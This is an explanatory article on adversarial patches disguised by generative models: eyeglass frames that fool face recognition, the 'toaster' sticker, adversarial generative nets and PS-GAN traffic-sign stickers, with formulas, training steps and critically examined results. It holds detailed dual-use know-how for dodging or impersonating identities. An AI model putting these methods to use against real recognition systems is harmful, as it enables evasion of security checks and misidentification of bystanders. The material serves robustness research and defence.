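# Adversarial patches disguised by generative models: eyeglasses, realistic stickers and soft-mask blending

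## What is an adversarial patch, and why disguise one?

An adversarial patch is a region of an image that makes a vision model give a wrong answer. It can be a sticker on a table, a pair of spectacle frames, a print on a shirt, or a block of pixels pasted into a digital file. Most other ways of deceiving vision models rely on changes too small for a person to see, but a patch's pixels can take any value, so people can see it. The first patches had conspicuous, meaningless patterns. From 2017 on, researchers trained generative models (neural networks that produce new images resembling those in a collection) to draw patches that could pass for ordinary objects or for part of the scene. This work is part of robustness research, which studies how machine-learning systems fail on inputs designed to make them fail.

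### A visible patch instead of faint noise

Adversarial patches grew out of research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that a neural network misclassifies them. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) describes the traditional method. The attacker starts with an image and searches for a similar one that the model assigns to a chosen wrong class with high probability, without changing any pixel by more than a small limit. The result looks unchanged to a person, but the attacker has to alter the whole image.

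That is hard to do to a physical scene. In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) tested attacks on face recognition. When they could alter every pixel of a face in the digital file, every attempt succeeded, with a mean change of only 1.7 per pixel. Printing and scanning a perturbation added an average error of 22.9 per pixel, more than thirteen times as much. Faint changes do sometimes survive printing. Brown and colleagues cite an experiment in which a printed adversarial image still fooled classifiers under different lighting, but the attacker printed the entire image, which can't be done with a living face.

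A patch gives up invisibility and replaces part of the picture outright. With one change of letters, the formula in Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, is

x' = (1 - M) * x + M * P

Here x is the original image, P is the patch laid out on a canvas of the same size, and x' is the image that reaches the model. The mask M specifies how much of each pixel comes from the patch, and the star means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The original pixel stays where M is 0, and the patch pixel replaces it where M is 1. For example, if M is 1 at a pixel where the original image has brightness 50 and the patch has 200, x' has brightness 200 there. There is no limit on the size of this change, in this case 150, but the mask does limit the patch's area and shape. Early masks contained only zeros and ones. Later methods use soft masks,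 which also allow values in between, so that the patch and background mix.

### What the attacker knows and wants

The victim model is the model that the patch is meant to fool. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the victim model's architecture and parameters, and can therefore compute a gradient, which shows how to change each pixel of the patch to make the wrong answer more likely. Attackers make nearly all patches by repeatedly changing the pixels in small steps in that direction.

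In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the model's parameters. One option is to query the victim model many times and learn from its outputs. Sharif and colleagues did this with Face++, a commercial face-recognition service that returned only the three most likely names with confidence scores. They trained it on ten people and attempted four impersonations with digitally added glasses, which they never printed. All four succeeded, after 25 to 134 queries on average. The other option is to make the patch on a surrogate model, which the attacker can inspect, and rely on transfer, meaning success against a model the patch was not made for. *FACESEC*, a framework for testing face-recognition systems, found that in black-box attacks accurate knowledge of the victim's architecture matters significantly more than knowledge of its training data.

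*Seeing Isn't Believing* (2025) slightly overstates the case when it describes early patches as assuming full white-box access. Brown and colleagues also trained one patch on four image classifiers and tested it on a fifth left out of training. The patch fooled the fifth classifier too, but doing so reliably took a far larger patch than simpler attacks need. A third-party phone app also misread their printed patch, but only when it filled a significant fraction of the picture.

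Attackers also differ in their goals. In face recognition, dodging means being recognised as anyone but oneself, and impersonation means being recognised as one chosen person. Impersonation is usually harder because the model must assign the image to one particular class, not just any wrong one. Papers report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the victim model gives the wrong answer the attacker wants, but the criterion for success varies between papers and affects the rate. In one of the 2016 eyeglass experiments, impersonation succeeded in 88% of images when the target only had to be the most likely identity, and in 75% when the system's confidence also had to be at least 0.85.

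### Surviving the camera

A patch tuned to a single photograph tends to fail in the next one, where the head has turned or the light has changed. The standard remedy is to train on many variations at once, a method with the name expectation over transformation. Brown and colleagues look for the patch P that maximises

E[ log Pr(target class | A(P, x, l, t)) ]

The operator A applies a transformation t, such as a rotation or a change of scale, to the patch and pastes it at location l onto image x. E is the average over random images, locations and transformations. In practice, each training step draws a few random combinations and adjusts the patch to work better across them. This averaging keeps the patch from depending on a particular background or an exact position. Wang and colleagues write that attacks on face recognition simulate variations such as changes of lighting and viewpoint in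 the same way.

### The eyeglasses of 2016

Sharif and colleagues chose eyeglass frames because people ordinarily wear them. The frames covered about 6.5% of the face image, roughly what real frames cover. Starting from a solid colour, the method adjusted the frames pixel by pixel to minimise a sum of three terms:

Σ loss(x', target) + a * TV(P) + b * NPS(P)

The first term adds up, over a set of photographs of the wearer, how far the model is from answering with the target person; for dodging, the aim is instead to make the wearer's own name unlikely. The constants a and b set the weight of two penalties. TV, total variation, is the smoothness penalty:

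TV(P) = Σ √( (P(i,j) − P(i+1,j))² + (P(i,j) − P(i,j+1))² )

Total variation sums the differences between each pixel and its neighbours below and to the right, so it is low when colours change gradually. The non-printability score (NPS) is high for colours that a printer cannot reproduce. At every step the method also shifted the frames by up to three pixels and rotated them by up to four degrees, so that the attack would still work if the glasses slipped slightly on the nose.

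Three of the paper's authors then wore printed frames in front of two face-recognition networks, one trained on ten people and one on 143. Dodging worked in 80% to 100% of images. Impersonation succeeded in 88% to 100% of images for four of the six wearer-and-target pairs, and in about 16% for the other two. One wearer could not dodge the ten-person network at all with the ordinary frames, but reached 80% with frames covering 10% of the image, which the authors concede were more conspicuous. The tests used indoor light, a fixed distance from the camera and neutral expressions, all of which made the attack easier. Wang and colleagues, citing a later paper on adversarial hats, say the method does not work against state-of-the-art face-recognition models.

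### The toaster sticker of 2017, and why both looked odd

Brown and colleagues wanted a patch that would work in any scene. In their best-known demonstration, an image classifier labels a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. The label changes to "toaster", with 99% confidence, when a round printed sticker is placed beside the banana. An ordinary picture of a toaster, used as a control, was much less effective than the patch. They argue that a classifier must give one label to a picture that may contain several things, so it learns to detect the most salient one, and that optimising the patch makes it more salient to the network than any real object.

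Patches look odd because the objective rewards only the wrong answer, and almost any arrangement of colours that produces one will do. The penalties in the eyeglass method don't change this much, because neither contains any information about what spectacles look like. Total variation compares each pixel with its neighbours, and the printability score checks each colour separately, so a smear of bright blotches with soft edges can satisfy both. *TRAP* (2026), which attacks newer models that control robots from camera images and instructions, reports that patches optimised without camouflage terms still tend to look meaningless and conspicuous.

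Brown and colleagues tried to disguise their patch as a tie-dye peace sign. They gave it a peace sign's outline and penalised its distance from a picture of a tie-dye pattern. The patch kept much of its effectiveness. This method works when the attacker has a particular picture in mind, but it doesn't capture what makes a sticker plausible in general.

### Two meanings of "stealthy"

The 2019 review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* says the toaster patch does not look like a real object, but in the same passage calls it "arguably inconspicuous". Both can be true because looking like a real object and being inconspicuous are different properties, though much of the literature calls both "stealthy".

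Realism is how much the patch, seen alone, looks like a genuine object of its kind. Context consistency is how well it matches the colour, texture and content around it. A well-drawn cartoon sticker in the middle of a stop sign is realistic but doesn't match its context, so people would take it for a real sticker but still notice it. A grey smudge on a grey road could match its context without resembling any object. Eyeglasses already match part of their context because people expect to see glasses on a face, but a strange texture on the frames can still draw attention.

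Recent papers tend to emphasize either realism or context. *Dynamic Deception* (2026) requires a patch to look natural and be something people can describe, which mostly concerns realism. *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) builds T-shirt patches from logos and cartoon characters so that the shirts don't seem strange. *IAP* (Dutta and Zhang, 2025) criticizes earlier methods for failing to produce "contextually coherent" patches, which makes the patches easy to notice.

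Stealth, which is how likely a patch is to escape a human observer's notice or suspicion, differs from both of these properties and can only be measured in experiments with people. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks* (2023) gathered human ratings and found that the setting changes how natural attacks look, some more than others. A ranking of two methods in one setting may therefore be biased, and the paper recommends reporting results from several settings.

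Making a patch stealthier can also make it less effective or less robust to changing conditions. Wei, Tang and colleagues (2022) call this a trilemma in *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision*, because existing methods usually trade one of these three qualities against another. The wearer who needed larger frames in 2016 is a small example.

### Who is watching, and what the patches are for

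Whether a patch needs a disguise depends on who else sees it. *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2019) contrasts two cases. At an airport where human operators monitor the face-recognition system, a guard could stop someone in garish glasses regardless of the software's output. A person unlocking a phone by face recognition may have no onlooker to worry about. Brown and colleagues note more generally that many models run without anyone checking each input, and that people who do notice a patch may take it for art. The 2016 paper adds another motive for disguise, which is that someone wearing ordinary-looking glasses can plausibly blame the software for the error afterwards.

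Researchers make adversarial patches to test models as well as to attack them. *FACESEC* used face accessories, among other perturbations, to test five face-recognition systems and a leading defence. Sharif and colleagues suggested in 2019 that defenders could add generated examples to a classifier's training data.

The third use is privacy. A worn patch can keep a camera from recording a recognisable face, whereas software that blurs faces starts from an identifiable image. Wei, Yu and Zhao (2026), in *Face De-Identification*, a survey of ways to hide faces from recognition, point out that wearers attract attention and suspicion however well the method works. They also find that researchers who design inconspicuous methods mostly argue that the methods are inconspicuous without measuring it. The survey's definition of privacy requires that the protected face match nobody else, but the attack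 literature counts a dodging attack as a success when the system names a stranger. That is a poor result for someone who only wants to be left alone, because it puts the stranger's name on a surveillance record.

### Models that learn what ordinary objects look like

Before turning to generative models, Sharif and colleagues tried to define inconspicuousness with rules. They started from plain colours and changed them gradually, and they tried symmetric and repeating patterns. The results were poor, partly because real frames are not necessarily symmetric. No formula describes ordinary eyewear, but a generative model can learn what it looks like from the many pictures available.

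A generative adversarial network (GAN) has two networks, a generator G and a discriminator D. G turns a short list of random numbers z into an image G(z), and the space of such lists is called the latent space. D takes an image and returns a number between 0 and 1, which is high if the image seems real. Training alternates between updating D and updating G. D is updated to raise Σ log D(real image) + Σ log(1 − D(G(z))), which is greatest when D returns 1 for every real image and 0 for every generated one. G is updated to lower Σ log(1 − D(G(z))), which falls when D returns higher numbers for generated images. As D gets better at detecting flaws, its gradients can be used to find which pixels G should change. Adversarial generative nets, the method of the 2019 paper, also train the generator against the victim model.

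A diffusion model learns to remove noise. Training takes a real image u₀ and mixes it with random noise n:

uₜ = √aₜ * u₀ + √(1 − aₜ) * n

As the step t increases, aₜ falls from almost 1 to almost 0, so noise gradually replaces the picture. A network receives uₜ and t and learns to predict the noise n, with the squared error as its loss. To make a new image, the model reverses this process, starting from pure noise and removing a little of the predicted noise at each of many steps. Many diffusion models do this on compact codes in a latent space, which a separate network then decodes into pixels. Many also accept a text prompt that steers the result. Adding only some noise to an existing picture and then removing it keeps the layout but redraws the details. A GAN produces its image in a single pass, so an attacker usually steers it through z or the generator's weights. With a diffusion model,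 the attacker can also intervene during the many denoising steps.

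## How does a generator learn to draw adversarial eyeglasses?

An adversarial generative net (AGN) is a GAN whose generator has to fool two networks at once. One is the discriminator, which compares generated eyeglass frames with real designs. The other is the victim model, a face-recognition network that receives a photograph of the wearer with the generated frames pasted on. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues introduced the method in a 2017 preprint, *Adversarial Generative Nets*. In the 2019 journal version, Sharif and colleagues kept the method and added tests under changing light and more comparisons.

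No formula defines ordinary eyewear, so the discriminator learns from a collection of real frames which features separate real designs from generated ones. The generator learns to make designs that resemble the collection, but its training doesn't account for whether an onlooker would notice the glasses on a face.

### The collection of frames

The researchers ran 430 image searches for words such as "eyewear", often combined with colours, styles and brands, and downloaded 26,520 pictures. Some were unsuitable because they showed cups, vases, brand logos or glasses on a model's face. To remove these, the researchers labelled 250 pictures by hand and trained a small classifier to pick out glasses on a white background. It found only 65% of the suitable pictures but accepted no unsuitable ones, leaving 8,340 pictures.

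Frames of different shapes are hard to line up with a face during training, so the team transferred the colours and texture of each pair onto one fixed outline. They did this twice per picture, with slightly different results, and produced 16,680 training images. They also replaced each colour with the nearest one their printer could reproduce. The generator therefore learned printable colours from its examples, whereas the 2016 method needed a separate penalty for unprintable ones.

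Every training image has the same outline, so the generator learns to draw only the surface pattern. In a side test, the team trained generators for six other outlines. Three of these worked about as well as the original, but the overall success rate did not improve.

### Pretraining and the two losses

The generator and discriminator first train on the collection as an ordinary GAN for 200 epochs, or passes through all the training images. The generator turns 25 random numbers between −1 and 1 into an image of 64 by 176 pixels. The team tried other input and image sizes but kept these because the resulting frames looked best and varied most. After this pretraining, the generator draws plausible frames but has not yet been trained to make them adversarial.

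The attack starts from these two networks. F is the victim model, and its parameters stay fixed throughout. The photograph of the wearer is x, and x + G(z) is the same photograph with generated frames pasted on. The plus sign is loose notation, since a mask of zeros and ones actually replaces the pixels under the frames. Training changes the generator's weights to lower

Σ log(1 − D(G(z))) − k * Σ LossF(x + G(z))

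The first sum is the ordinary GAN loss, which rewards realistic frames. LossF is high when the victim model gives the wrong answer that the attacker wants, and the minus sign means that training raises it. It has one form for each goal:

Dodging: LossF = (sum of everyone else's probabilities) − (wearer's probability)

Impersonation: LossF = (target's probability) − (sum of everyone else's probabilities)

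Because the probabilities add up to 1, the dodging loss simplifies to 1 − 2p and the impersonation loss to 2q − 1, where p is the probability the model gives the wearer and q is the probability it gives the target. If the glasses lower p from 0.9 to 0.1, the dodging loss rises from −0.8 to 0.8. This loss depends only on p, so it doesn't matter which other person the model names instead. The team chose these formulas over more common loss functions because training converged faster with them.

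### One round of training

As in any GAN, training alternates between the discriminator and the generator. Each update of the generator has five steps:

1. If the current frames already fool the victim model, training stops.
2. Otherwise, the algorithm uses the discriminator to compute d1, the direction in which the frames' pixels should change to look more real.
3. It pastes the frames onto photographs of the wearer and uses the victim model to compute d2, the direction in which the pixels should change to make the wrong answer more likely.
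4. It scales d1 and d2 to the same length and mixes them.
5. It adjusts the generator's weights so that the generated frames move in the mixed direction.

The scaling matters because the two gradients can differ greatly in size. Imagine frames with only two pixels, where d1 = (0.3, 0.4) and d2 = (6, −8). The length of d1 is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5, and the length of d2 is 10. The algorithm shrinks the longer gradient to the length of the shorter one, so d2 becomes (0.3, −0.4). With k = 0.25, the value that the team used, the mixture is

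d = k * d1 + (1 − k) * d2 = 0.25 * (0.3, 0.4) + 0.75 * (0.3, −0.4) = (0.3, −0.2)

Both gradients push the first pixel in the same direction, so it changes by the full 0.3. They push the second in opposite directions. The gradient for fooling the victim model outweighs the discriminator's there, but the pixel changes only half as much as it would with that gradient alone. Without the scaling, the mixture would be (4.575, −5.9), which has almost exactly the direction of the original d2, so the discriminator would have hardly any influence.

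The paper uses k inconsistently. In the loss formula, k multiplies LossF, so a larger k puts more weight on fooling the victim model, but in the algorithm k multiplies d1, so a larger k puts more weight on realism. The accompanying explanation matches the algorithm, so k = 0.25 gives fooling three times the weight of realism. In the loss formula, the same value would give realism four times the weight of fooling.

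### Why training stops so early

The team trained for at most one epoch because longer runs produced conspicuous glasses. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, was a quarter of that in pretraining. If each batch held 260 images, as in pretraining, an epoch had about 64 steps, and only half of them changed the generator.

So the discriminator did not keep the glasses realistic by itself, even though it continued training alongside the generator. This isn't surprising, since fooling has three quarters of the weight. Much of the realism probably comes from pretraining the generator on plausible designs and stopping before it moves far from them. Neither version of the paper tests the attack without the discriminator, so it's unclear how much the discriminator contributes at this stage.

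Training produces a generator instead of a single patch, and the generator turns new random numbers into new designs. An attacker could use this variety to avoid repeating a known pattern.

The method also works on images other than eyeglasses, such as handwritten digits, where it generates the whole image instead of a patch. The team pretrained one GAN for each digit and then trained the generators against a digit classifier that was 99.48% accurate. The classifier got 8.34% of 600,000 generated digits wrong. Some of these could have been illegible to people too, so the team kept only the tenth that scored best on an automatic estimate of realism and legibility, which left 5,004.

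### Digital results: similar success, better disguise

The team attacked models built from two face-recognition networks, VGG-Face and OpenFace. VGG-Face is large, with about 269 million parameters, while OpenFace has fewer than 4 million and was designed for phones and other small devices. From each network, the team built one model that distinguishes 10 people and one that distinguishes 143.

Ordinary glasses can also make a face-recognition model misidentify people. When the researchers pasted frames from the pretrained generator onto test photographs, the 143-person VGG model gave a wrong name 27% of the time. They therefore added photographs with generated glasses to the training data of all four models. Afterwards, the error rate with ordinary frames was at most 5% on the VGG models, but still 14% on the smaller OpenFace model and 22% on the larger one. The larger OpenFace model was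 only 86% accurate to begin with.

In the digital tests, dodging counted as successful only if the wearer's own probability fell below 0.01, and impersonation only if the target's exceeded 0.92. AGNs and the 2016 method both dodged in every attempt. Their impersonation rates differed:

| Victim model | AGN | 2016 method | 2016 method, pixel change capped at 0.47 | PGD, pixel change capped at 0.12 |
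|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, 10 people | 100% | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| VGG, 143 people | 88% | 98% | 82% | 3% |
| OpenFace, 10 people | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| OpenFace, 143 people | 90% | 88% | 78% | 11% |

PGD is a standard attack that limits how far each pixel may change, measured here on a scale from 0 to 1. It also did much worse at dodging, with success rates of 37% to 85%.

In the digital attack, the 2016 method did better than AGNs against the larger VGG model and about equally well against the other three. Its task was easier because the team left out its smoothness and printability penalties for this test, so its frames only had to fool the model. The AGN frames also had to resemble real designs, which reduced their success only slightly. Capping the pixel changes, another way to try to make frames less conspicuous, lowered the success rate, and in the team's study with 301 participants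 the capped frames looked no more real than the uncapped ones. AGNs were about as successful when they also had to fool a detector of adversarial images.

### Three wearers in one room

In the physical test, three of the authors wore printed eyeglass frames. Each attempted dodging and impersonation against all four models, for twelve trials of each kind. The generators trained on 45 photographs of each wearer with the head at different angles, and software aligned the eyeglasses with the head in each photograph. The researchers then filmed the wearers moving their heads and measured success in about 75 video frames per trial. The criterion was looser than in the digital tests. Dodging succeeded in a video frame if the model ranked anyone other than the wearer as most likely, and impersonation succeeded if it ranked the target as most likely.

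On average, dodging succeeded in 97% of video frames with AGNs and 67% with the 2016 method. The paper gives 70% and 31% for impersonation. The 70% seems to be left over from the preprint, because the trial results in the journal version average 68%, a figure that the paper also gives elsewhere. Averages for each wearer, calculated from the journal's results for the four models, show where the differences come from:

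| Wearer | Dodging, AGN | Dodging, 2016 method | Impersonation, AGN | Impersonation, 2016 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 9% | 69% | 0% |
| B | 99% | 96% | 70% | 50% |
| C | 99% | 95% | 64% | 43% |

Almost all of the difference in dodging comes from wearer A. With the 2016 method, A could not dodge three of the four models in any video frame, while B and C did nearly as well as they did with AGNs. The team reports that this difference is statistically significant (p = 0.03), but the twelve trials are not independent because they involve only three faces. The advantage in impersonation is more convincing because all three wearers had it.

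However, the impersonation averages leave out failed targets. When the glasses failed to impersonate a randomly chosen target, the team picked another. They tried 22 targets to get twelve results they counted as successes, including four targets in one trial. The glasses failed mainly because many pixels were close to pure black or white and did not print properly, so learning from printable examples did not guarantee printable output. If the ten discarded attempts fooled the model in no video frames, the average over all 22 would be about 37%. The paper reports the 2016 method's results only for the twelve targets the team kept, which probably favours AGNs in the comparison.

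The successes also varied widely. Wearer C passed for the actor Brad Pitt in every video frame on one model, but for Daniel Radcliffe in only 3% of frames on another, and the team counted both as successes. A system can require a minimum confidence before it accepts a match, and with such thresholds, four of the twelve impersonations would have failed in every video frame.

The two versions of the paper differ on how Sharif and colleagues chose which designs to print. In both, they sampled 48 designs from each generator. They say in the journal version that they kept the one that did best digitally, but in the preprint that they kept the best twelve and printed designs from among them until one worked. Most of the trial results are the same in both versions, so some of the journal's figures may also reflect repeated tries.

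The team ran a separate test in light that ranged from dim, as in a corridor, to bright, as in a shop. The wearers kept their heads still, and the team trained the generators with a model of how brightness changes the eyeglasses' colours. Dodging succeeded in 96% of video frames and impersonation in 61%. Without the brightness model, wearer A's dodging rate fell from 88% to 40%, but with so few trials this difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.06).

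Tilting the head up or down by 10 degrees roughly halved the odds of success against the VGG models but tripled them against the OpenFace models. The preprint had analysed both families together, reported that tilting helped the attacker, and recommended placing cameras at face level. The later analysis supports that advice only for OpenFace.

### Universal glasses

*Invisible Mask* (2018) is a convenient place to find an early complaint about the original glasses: 

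an attacker has to make a new pair for every target. *Invisible Mask* proposes reusable infrared lights instead. AGNs go some way towards answering the complaint for dodging, because one set of designs can serve many wearers, including people whose photographs the generator never trained on. Impersonation still needs glasses made for a particular wearer and target.

To make universal glasses, the team trained the generator on photographs of many people. When the group was large, the generator produced conspicuous patterns that did not look like real eyewear. The team therefore sorted the people into clusters of about ten with similar faces, as measured by the victim model, and trained a separate generator for each cluster. A single plausible pattern should be easier to find for similar faces.

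The researchers tested this digitally on the two 143-person models, training the generator on 100 people and using the other 43 to see whether the glasses worked for strangers. With ten designs available, 92% of the strangers could dodge VGG and 94% could dodge OpenFace. With only five people in training and five designs, more than half of the strangers could still dodge either model.

In these figures, a person counts as a success if at least one of the designs worked for them. The figures are also somewhat high because the team chose the designs using results from the test photographs. From a pool of at least 100, they first took the design that fooled the model for the most people, then the one that worked for the most people the model still recognised, and so on. Someone making glasses for unknown wearers would not have these results to choose by. The team did not print any universal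 glasses, so it's unknown how well they would work when printed and photographed.

### Transfer works better in one direction

The team never trained the glasses to transfer between architectures, but they tested whether dodging glasses made for one family would work on the other. The results depend heavily on the direction:

| Test | Made for VGG, tested on OpenFace | Made for OpenFace, tested on VGG |
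|---|---|---|
| Digital, 10 people | 63% | 10% |
| Digital, 143 people | 88% | 12% |
| Digital, universal glasses | 82% | 26% |
| Printed, 10 people (journal) | 44% | 28% |
| Printed, 143 people (journal) | 52% | 20% |
| Printed, 10 people (preprint) | 18% | 0% |
| Printed, 143 people (preprint) | 7% | 0% |

For the printed glasses, the percentages cover only video frames that had already fooled the original model.

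Part of the imbalance comes from OpenFace's own errors. The larger OpenFace model misidentified wearers of ordinary generated glasses 22% of the time, so the attack doesn't account for all of the 88%. The paper suggests that OpenFace may be easier to confuse because it has so few parameters. Whatever the cause, an attacker who used OpenFace as a surrogate for a VGG victim would usually fail.

For printed glasses, the preprint concludes that dodging attacks "do not transfer well", while the journal version reports several times as much transfer and doesn't comment on the change. The digital figures match apart from rounding. The results therefore support the direction of the imbalance well for this one pair of architectures, but they don't establish how much transfer to expect from printed glasses.

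### Limits of the evidence

The physical tests used three members of the research team, who stood at a fixed distance from the camera with neutral expressions, in a single room without outside windows. The researchers had full access to the victim models. The tests did not include people walking past a camera, talking or standing in a crowd.

The models also recognized only 10 or 143 people each. In the physical trial, impersonation succeeded in an average of 80% of video frames on the 10-person models and 55% on the 143-person models. Six trials per model size are too few to establish a trend, but the digital results also suggest that impersonation is harder on larger models, since only those resisted any attempts. Impersonating a particular person could be harder still on a system that searches thousands of faces, but these experiments didn't test one.

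According to the survey *Face De-Identification*, the small area of eyeglass frames led researchers to try larger patches and stickers. Glasses are also easy to take off, and *Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup* (2021) calls accessory attacks impractical because places such as airports require people to remove these objects. Sharif and colleagues had notified the US Transportation Security Administration of their findings and suggested that travellers take off glasses and hats before face recognition.

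Finally, VGG-Face and OpenFace are now old architectures. *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* (2020), a review, already describes physical attacks by other groups on ArcFace, a newer face-recognition model. The AGN results show that a generator could disguise an attack on the two older models, but the success rates don't apply to newer ones, which later eyeglass attacks have targeted with pretrained generators.

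## How are adversarial stickers made to look real and match their surroundings?

In adversarial generative nets, the discriminator receives only the eyeglass frames. But people see a sticker together with the object underneath it, so *Perceptual-Sensitive GAN for Generating Adversarial Patches* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2019) gives the discriminator the whole picture with the patch in place. Its method, PS-GAN, turns an ordinary doodle into an adversarial patch. Some later methods imitate the background instead, which helps the patch match its surroundings but ties it to one picture or one kind of object.

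### From a doodle to an adversarial patch

Scrawls and stickers are common on street signs in old cities, so Liu and colleagues reasoned that a patch resembling one would look natural there. The attacker starts with a seed patch, such as a doodle of a backpack, and feeds it to a generator. The generator is a U-Net, a network that shrinks an image and then enlarges it, with shortcuts that carry fine detail from the shrinking half to the enlarging half, so the output can keep the lines of the doodle. Each patch is 16 by 16 pixels in a 128 by 128 picture, or about 1.5% of its area.

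Training combines three terms:

L = L_GAN + λ * L_patch + γ * L_adv

L_GAN = log D(δ, x) + log(1 − D(δ, x + G(δ)))

L_patch = ‖G(δ) − δ‖

L_adv = log P(correct label | x + G(δ))

Here δ is the seed, x is the clean picture, and x + G(δ) is the picture with the generated patch pasted on. D learns to raise L_GAN, and G learns to lower the whole sum. Each term is averaged over many pictures and seeds. The discriminator gets several updates for each generator update, a schedule that *Feasibility of Inconspicuous GAN-generated Adversarial Patches against Object Detection* (2022) likens to a Wasserstein GAN's. According to the supplement to *Perceptual-Sensitive GAN for Generating Adversarial Patches*, the team used WGAN-GP, a version of the Wasserstein GAN, to keep training stable.

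L_patch alone would be lowest when the generator returns the seed unchanged, which gives a harmless doodle. L_adv alone would give a meaningless pattern like those of early patches. L_GAN alone would favor redrawing the part of the sign that the patch covers, so that the patch disappears. This is because the discriminator compares patched pictures with clean ones, and most clean signs have no doodles, so even a perfectly drawn doodle would reveal the patch. L_GAN therefore partly conflicts with L_patch, which rewards a realistic doodle.

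The generator can't do much to match a patch to its surroundings, because it doesn't seem to receive the picture. Liu and colleagues describe both the seed and the picture as inputs, but in their formulas and training algorithm the generator gets only the seed. The algorithm pastes each generated patch onto every picture in a batch of 64, so at best the patch can take on colours that many signs share.

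The team set the weights γ to 1 and λ between 0.002 and 0.005. Suppose the generator changes each of the patch's 768 colour values by 0.1, on a scale from −1 to 1. L_patch is then √(768 * 0.1²), or about 2.8, which adds at most 0.005 * 2.8 = 0.014 to the loss. If the same change lowers the probability of the correct label from 0.9 to 0.1, L_adv falls by 2.2, about 160 times as much. With the formula as printed, the patch's distance from the seed therefore has very little effect on training until L_adv can hardly fall any further.

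Later researchers have criticised both the realism of PS-GAN's patches and how well they fit their surroundings. According to *Generating Visually Realistic Adversarial Patch* (2023), the patches are still less realistic than real scrawls. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Outline of Deception*, find such patches plausible in themselves but out of place on a sign. Neither criticism is based on a test with people. Liu and colleagues didn't base their original claim on one either, and judged the appearance of their patches from example pictures.

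### Choosing where the patch goes

PS-GAN chooses the patch's position with Grad-CAM, a method for finding which parts of a picture most influence a classifier's answer. Inside the classifier, the picture becomes a stack of feature maps. Each map is a grid of numbers that show how strongly some learned pattern, such as a red curve, occurs at each position. Grad-CAM gives every map A_k a weight and adds the maps up:

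w_k = average over all positions of ∂(class score)/∂A_k

attention = max(0, Σ w_k * A_k)

For example, suppose two feature maps have weights 0.5 and −0.2. At a position where their values are 4 and 5, the attention is 0.5 * 4 − 0.2 * 5 = 1. Where the values are 1 and 6, the sum is −0.7, and negative sums are set to 0, so the attention is 0. The patch goes where attention is high, since a change there should affect the model's answer most.

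To check this, Liu and colleagues trained the attack separately at 64 fixed positions and recorded how much distortion the patch needed to succeed half the time. They report that the positions needing the least distortion matched the attention map, but they give no measure of the match. They computed their maps on VGG16, a widely used image classifier, even when attacking a different network, so the method assumes that different classifiers rely on similar parts of a picture.

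### How well PS-GAN works

The team attacked a traffic-sign network called VY on 20 classes of German traffic signs, using doodles as seeds. They also attacked VGG16 on four classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The classes were monkeys, dogs, cats and dining tables, and the seeds were apples, oranges and baseballs.

Liu and colleagues call the threat model "semi-whitebox" because the generator trains against the victim model but can then make new patches without further access to it. The table gives the victim model's accuracy, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

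| Picture shown to the victim model | Traffic signs | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 89.5% | 87.6% |
| Unchanged seed | 85.6% | 67.6% |
| PS-GAN, strong limit on distortion | 12.5% | 25.0% |
| PS-GAN, weak limit on distortion | 1.5% | 4.7% |
| Method of Brown and colleagues | 4.7% | 6.3% |
| LaVAN, another undisguised patch | 3.1% | 4.7% |

On ImageNet, almost a third of the drop in accuracy comes from the seed image itself. An unchanged picture of an apple, orange or baseball lowers accuracy by 20 points, perhaps because the classifier sometimes names the pasted object. On traffic signs, an unchanged doodle lowers accuracy by only 3.9 points, so nearly all of the drop comes from the adversarial changes.

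Making patches look more natural also weakens the attack. With a weak limit on distortion, PS-GAN's patches work at least as well as undisguised ones but look less natural. With a strong limit, the victim model still identifies one sign in eight correctly.

PS-GAN's practical advantage is that its trained generator makes a patch in about 0.1 seconds, while the undisguised methods need more than a minute because they optimise each patch from scratch. These times don't include the 250 epochs of training for the generator.

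The team tested black-box transfer only on traffic signs, using VY, VGG16, two variants of each and a ResNet. The variants had either a different activation function (the formula applied to each unit's output) or separate training data. Accuracy on patches made for another model ranged from 1.6% to 37.5%. These are strong attack results, but most of the models were closely related.

The results also depended heavily on the victim model. VY was 12.5% accurate against patches made for it, but only 1.6% to 9.4% accurate against patches made for the other six models. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the greater capacity of networks such as VGG16, which may produce better patches. VY also seems easy to fool, since VGG16 was still 31.3% accurate against patches made for it.

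In a physical test, the team trained the generator further for a real speed-limit sign and photographed the sign with four different printed patches, from up to five metres away. Accuracy fell from 86.7% to 17.2%, but the test covered only one sign.

### Redrawing what lies under the patch

Luo, Bai and Zhao (2020) dropped the seed sticker in *Generating Adversarial yet Inconspicuous Patches with a Single Image*. Their generator trains on a single picture and produces a patch that imitates the part of the picture it covers. They added more tests in a longer version, *Inconspicuous Adversarial Patches for Fooling Image Recognition Systems on Mobile Devices* (Bai, Luo and Zhao, 2021), and named the method IAP. It is unrelated to the IAP that Dutta and Zhang published in 2025.

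Grad-CAM is again used to choose where the patch goes. The method then builds the patch from coarse to fine, using scaled-down copies of the picture and a separate generator and discriminator for each scale. Suppose the finished patch is 40 by 40 pixels and each copy is half as wide as the next. At the smallest scale, the patch is only 10 by 10 pixels, so the first generator mainly sets the broad colours. Its parameters stay fixed after training. The second generator takes the enlarged result plus random noise and produces a patch of 20 by 20 pixels, and the third adds the finest detail at full size.

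At scale i, the generator minimises

L = L_adv + α * L_GAN + β * ‖G_i − p_i‖² + γ * TV

The attack term L_adv falls as the victim model moves away from the correct answer, and TV is again total variation. The third term resembles L_patch in PS-GAN, but p_i is the original piece of the picture instead of a doodle. This removes the conflict in PS-GAN, because the discriminator and the third term now both reward a patch that matches the background, and only the attack term opposes them.

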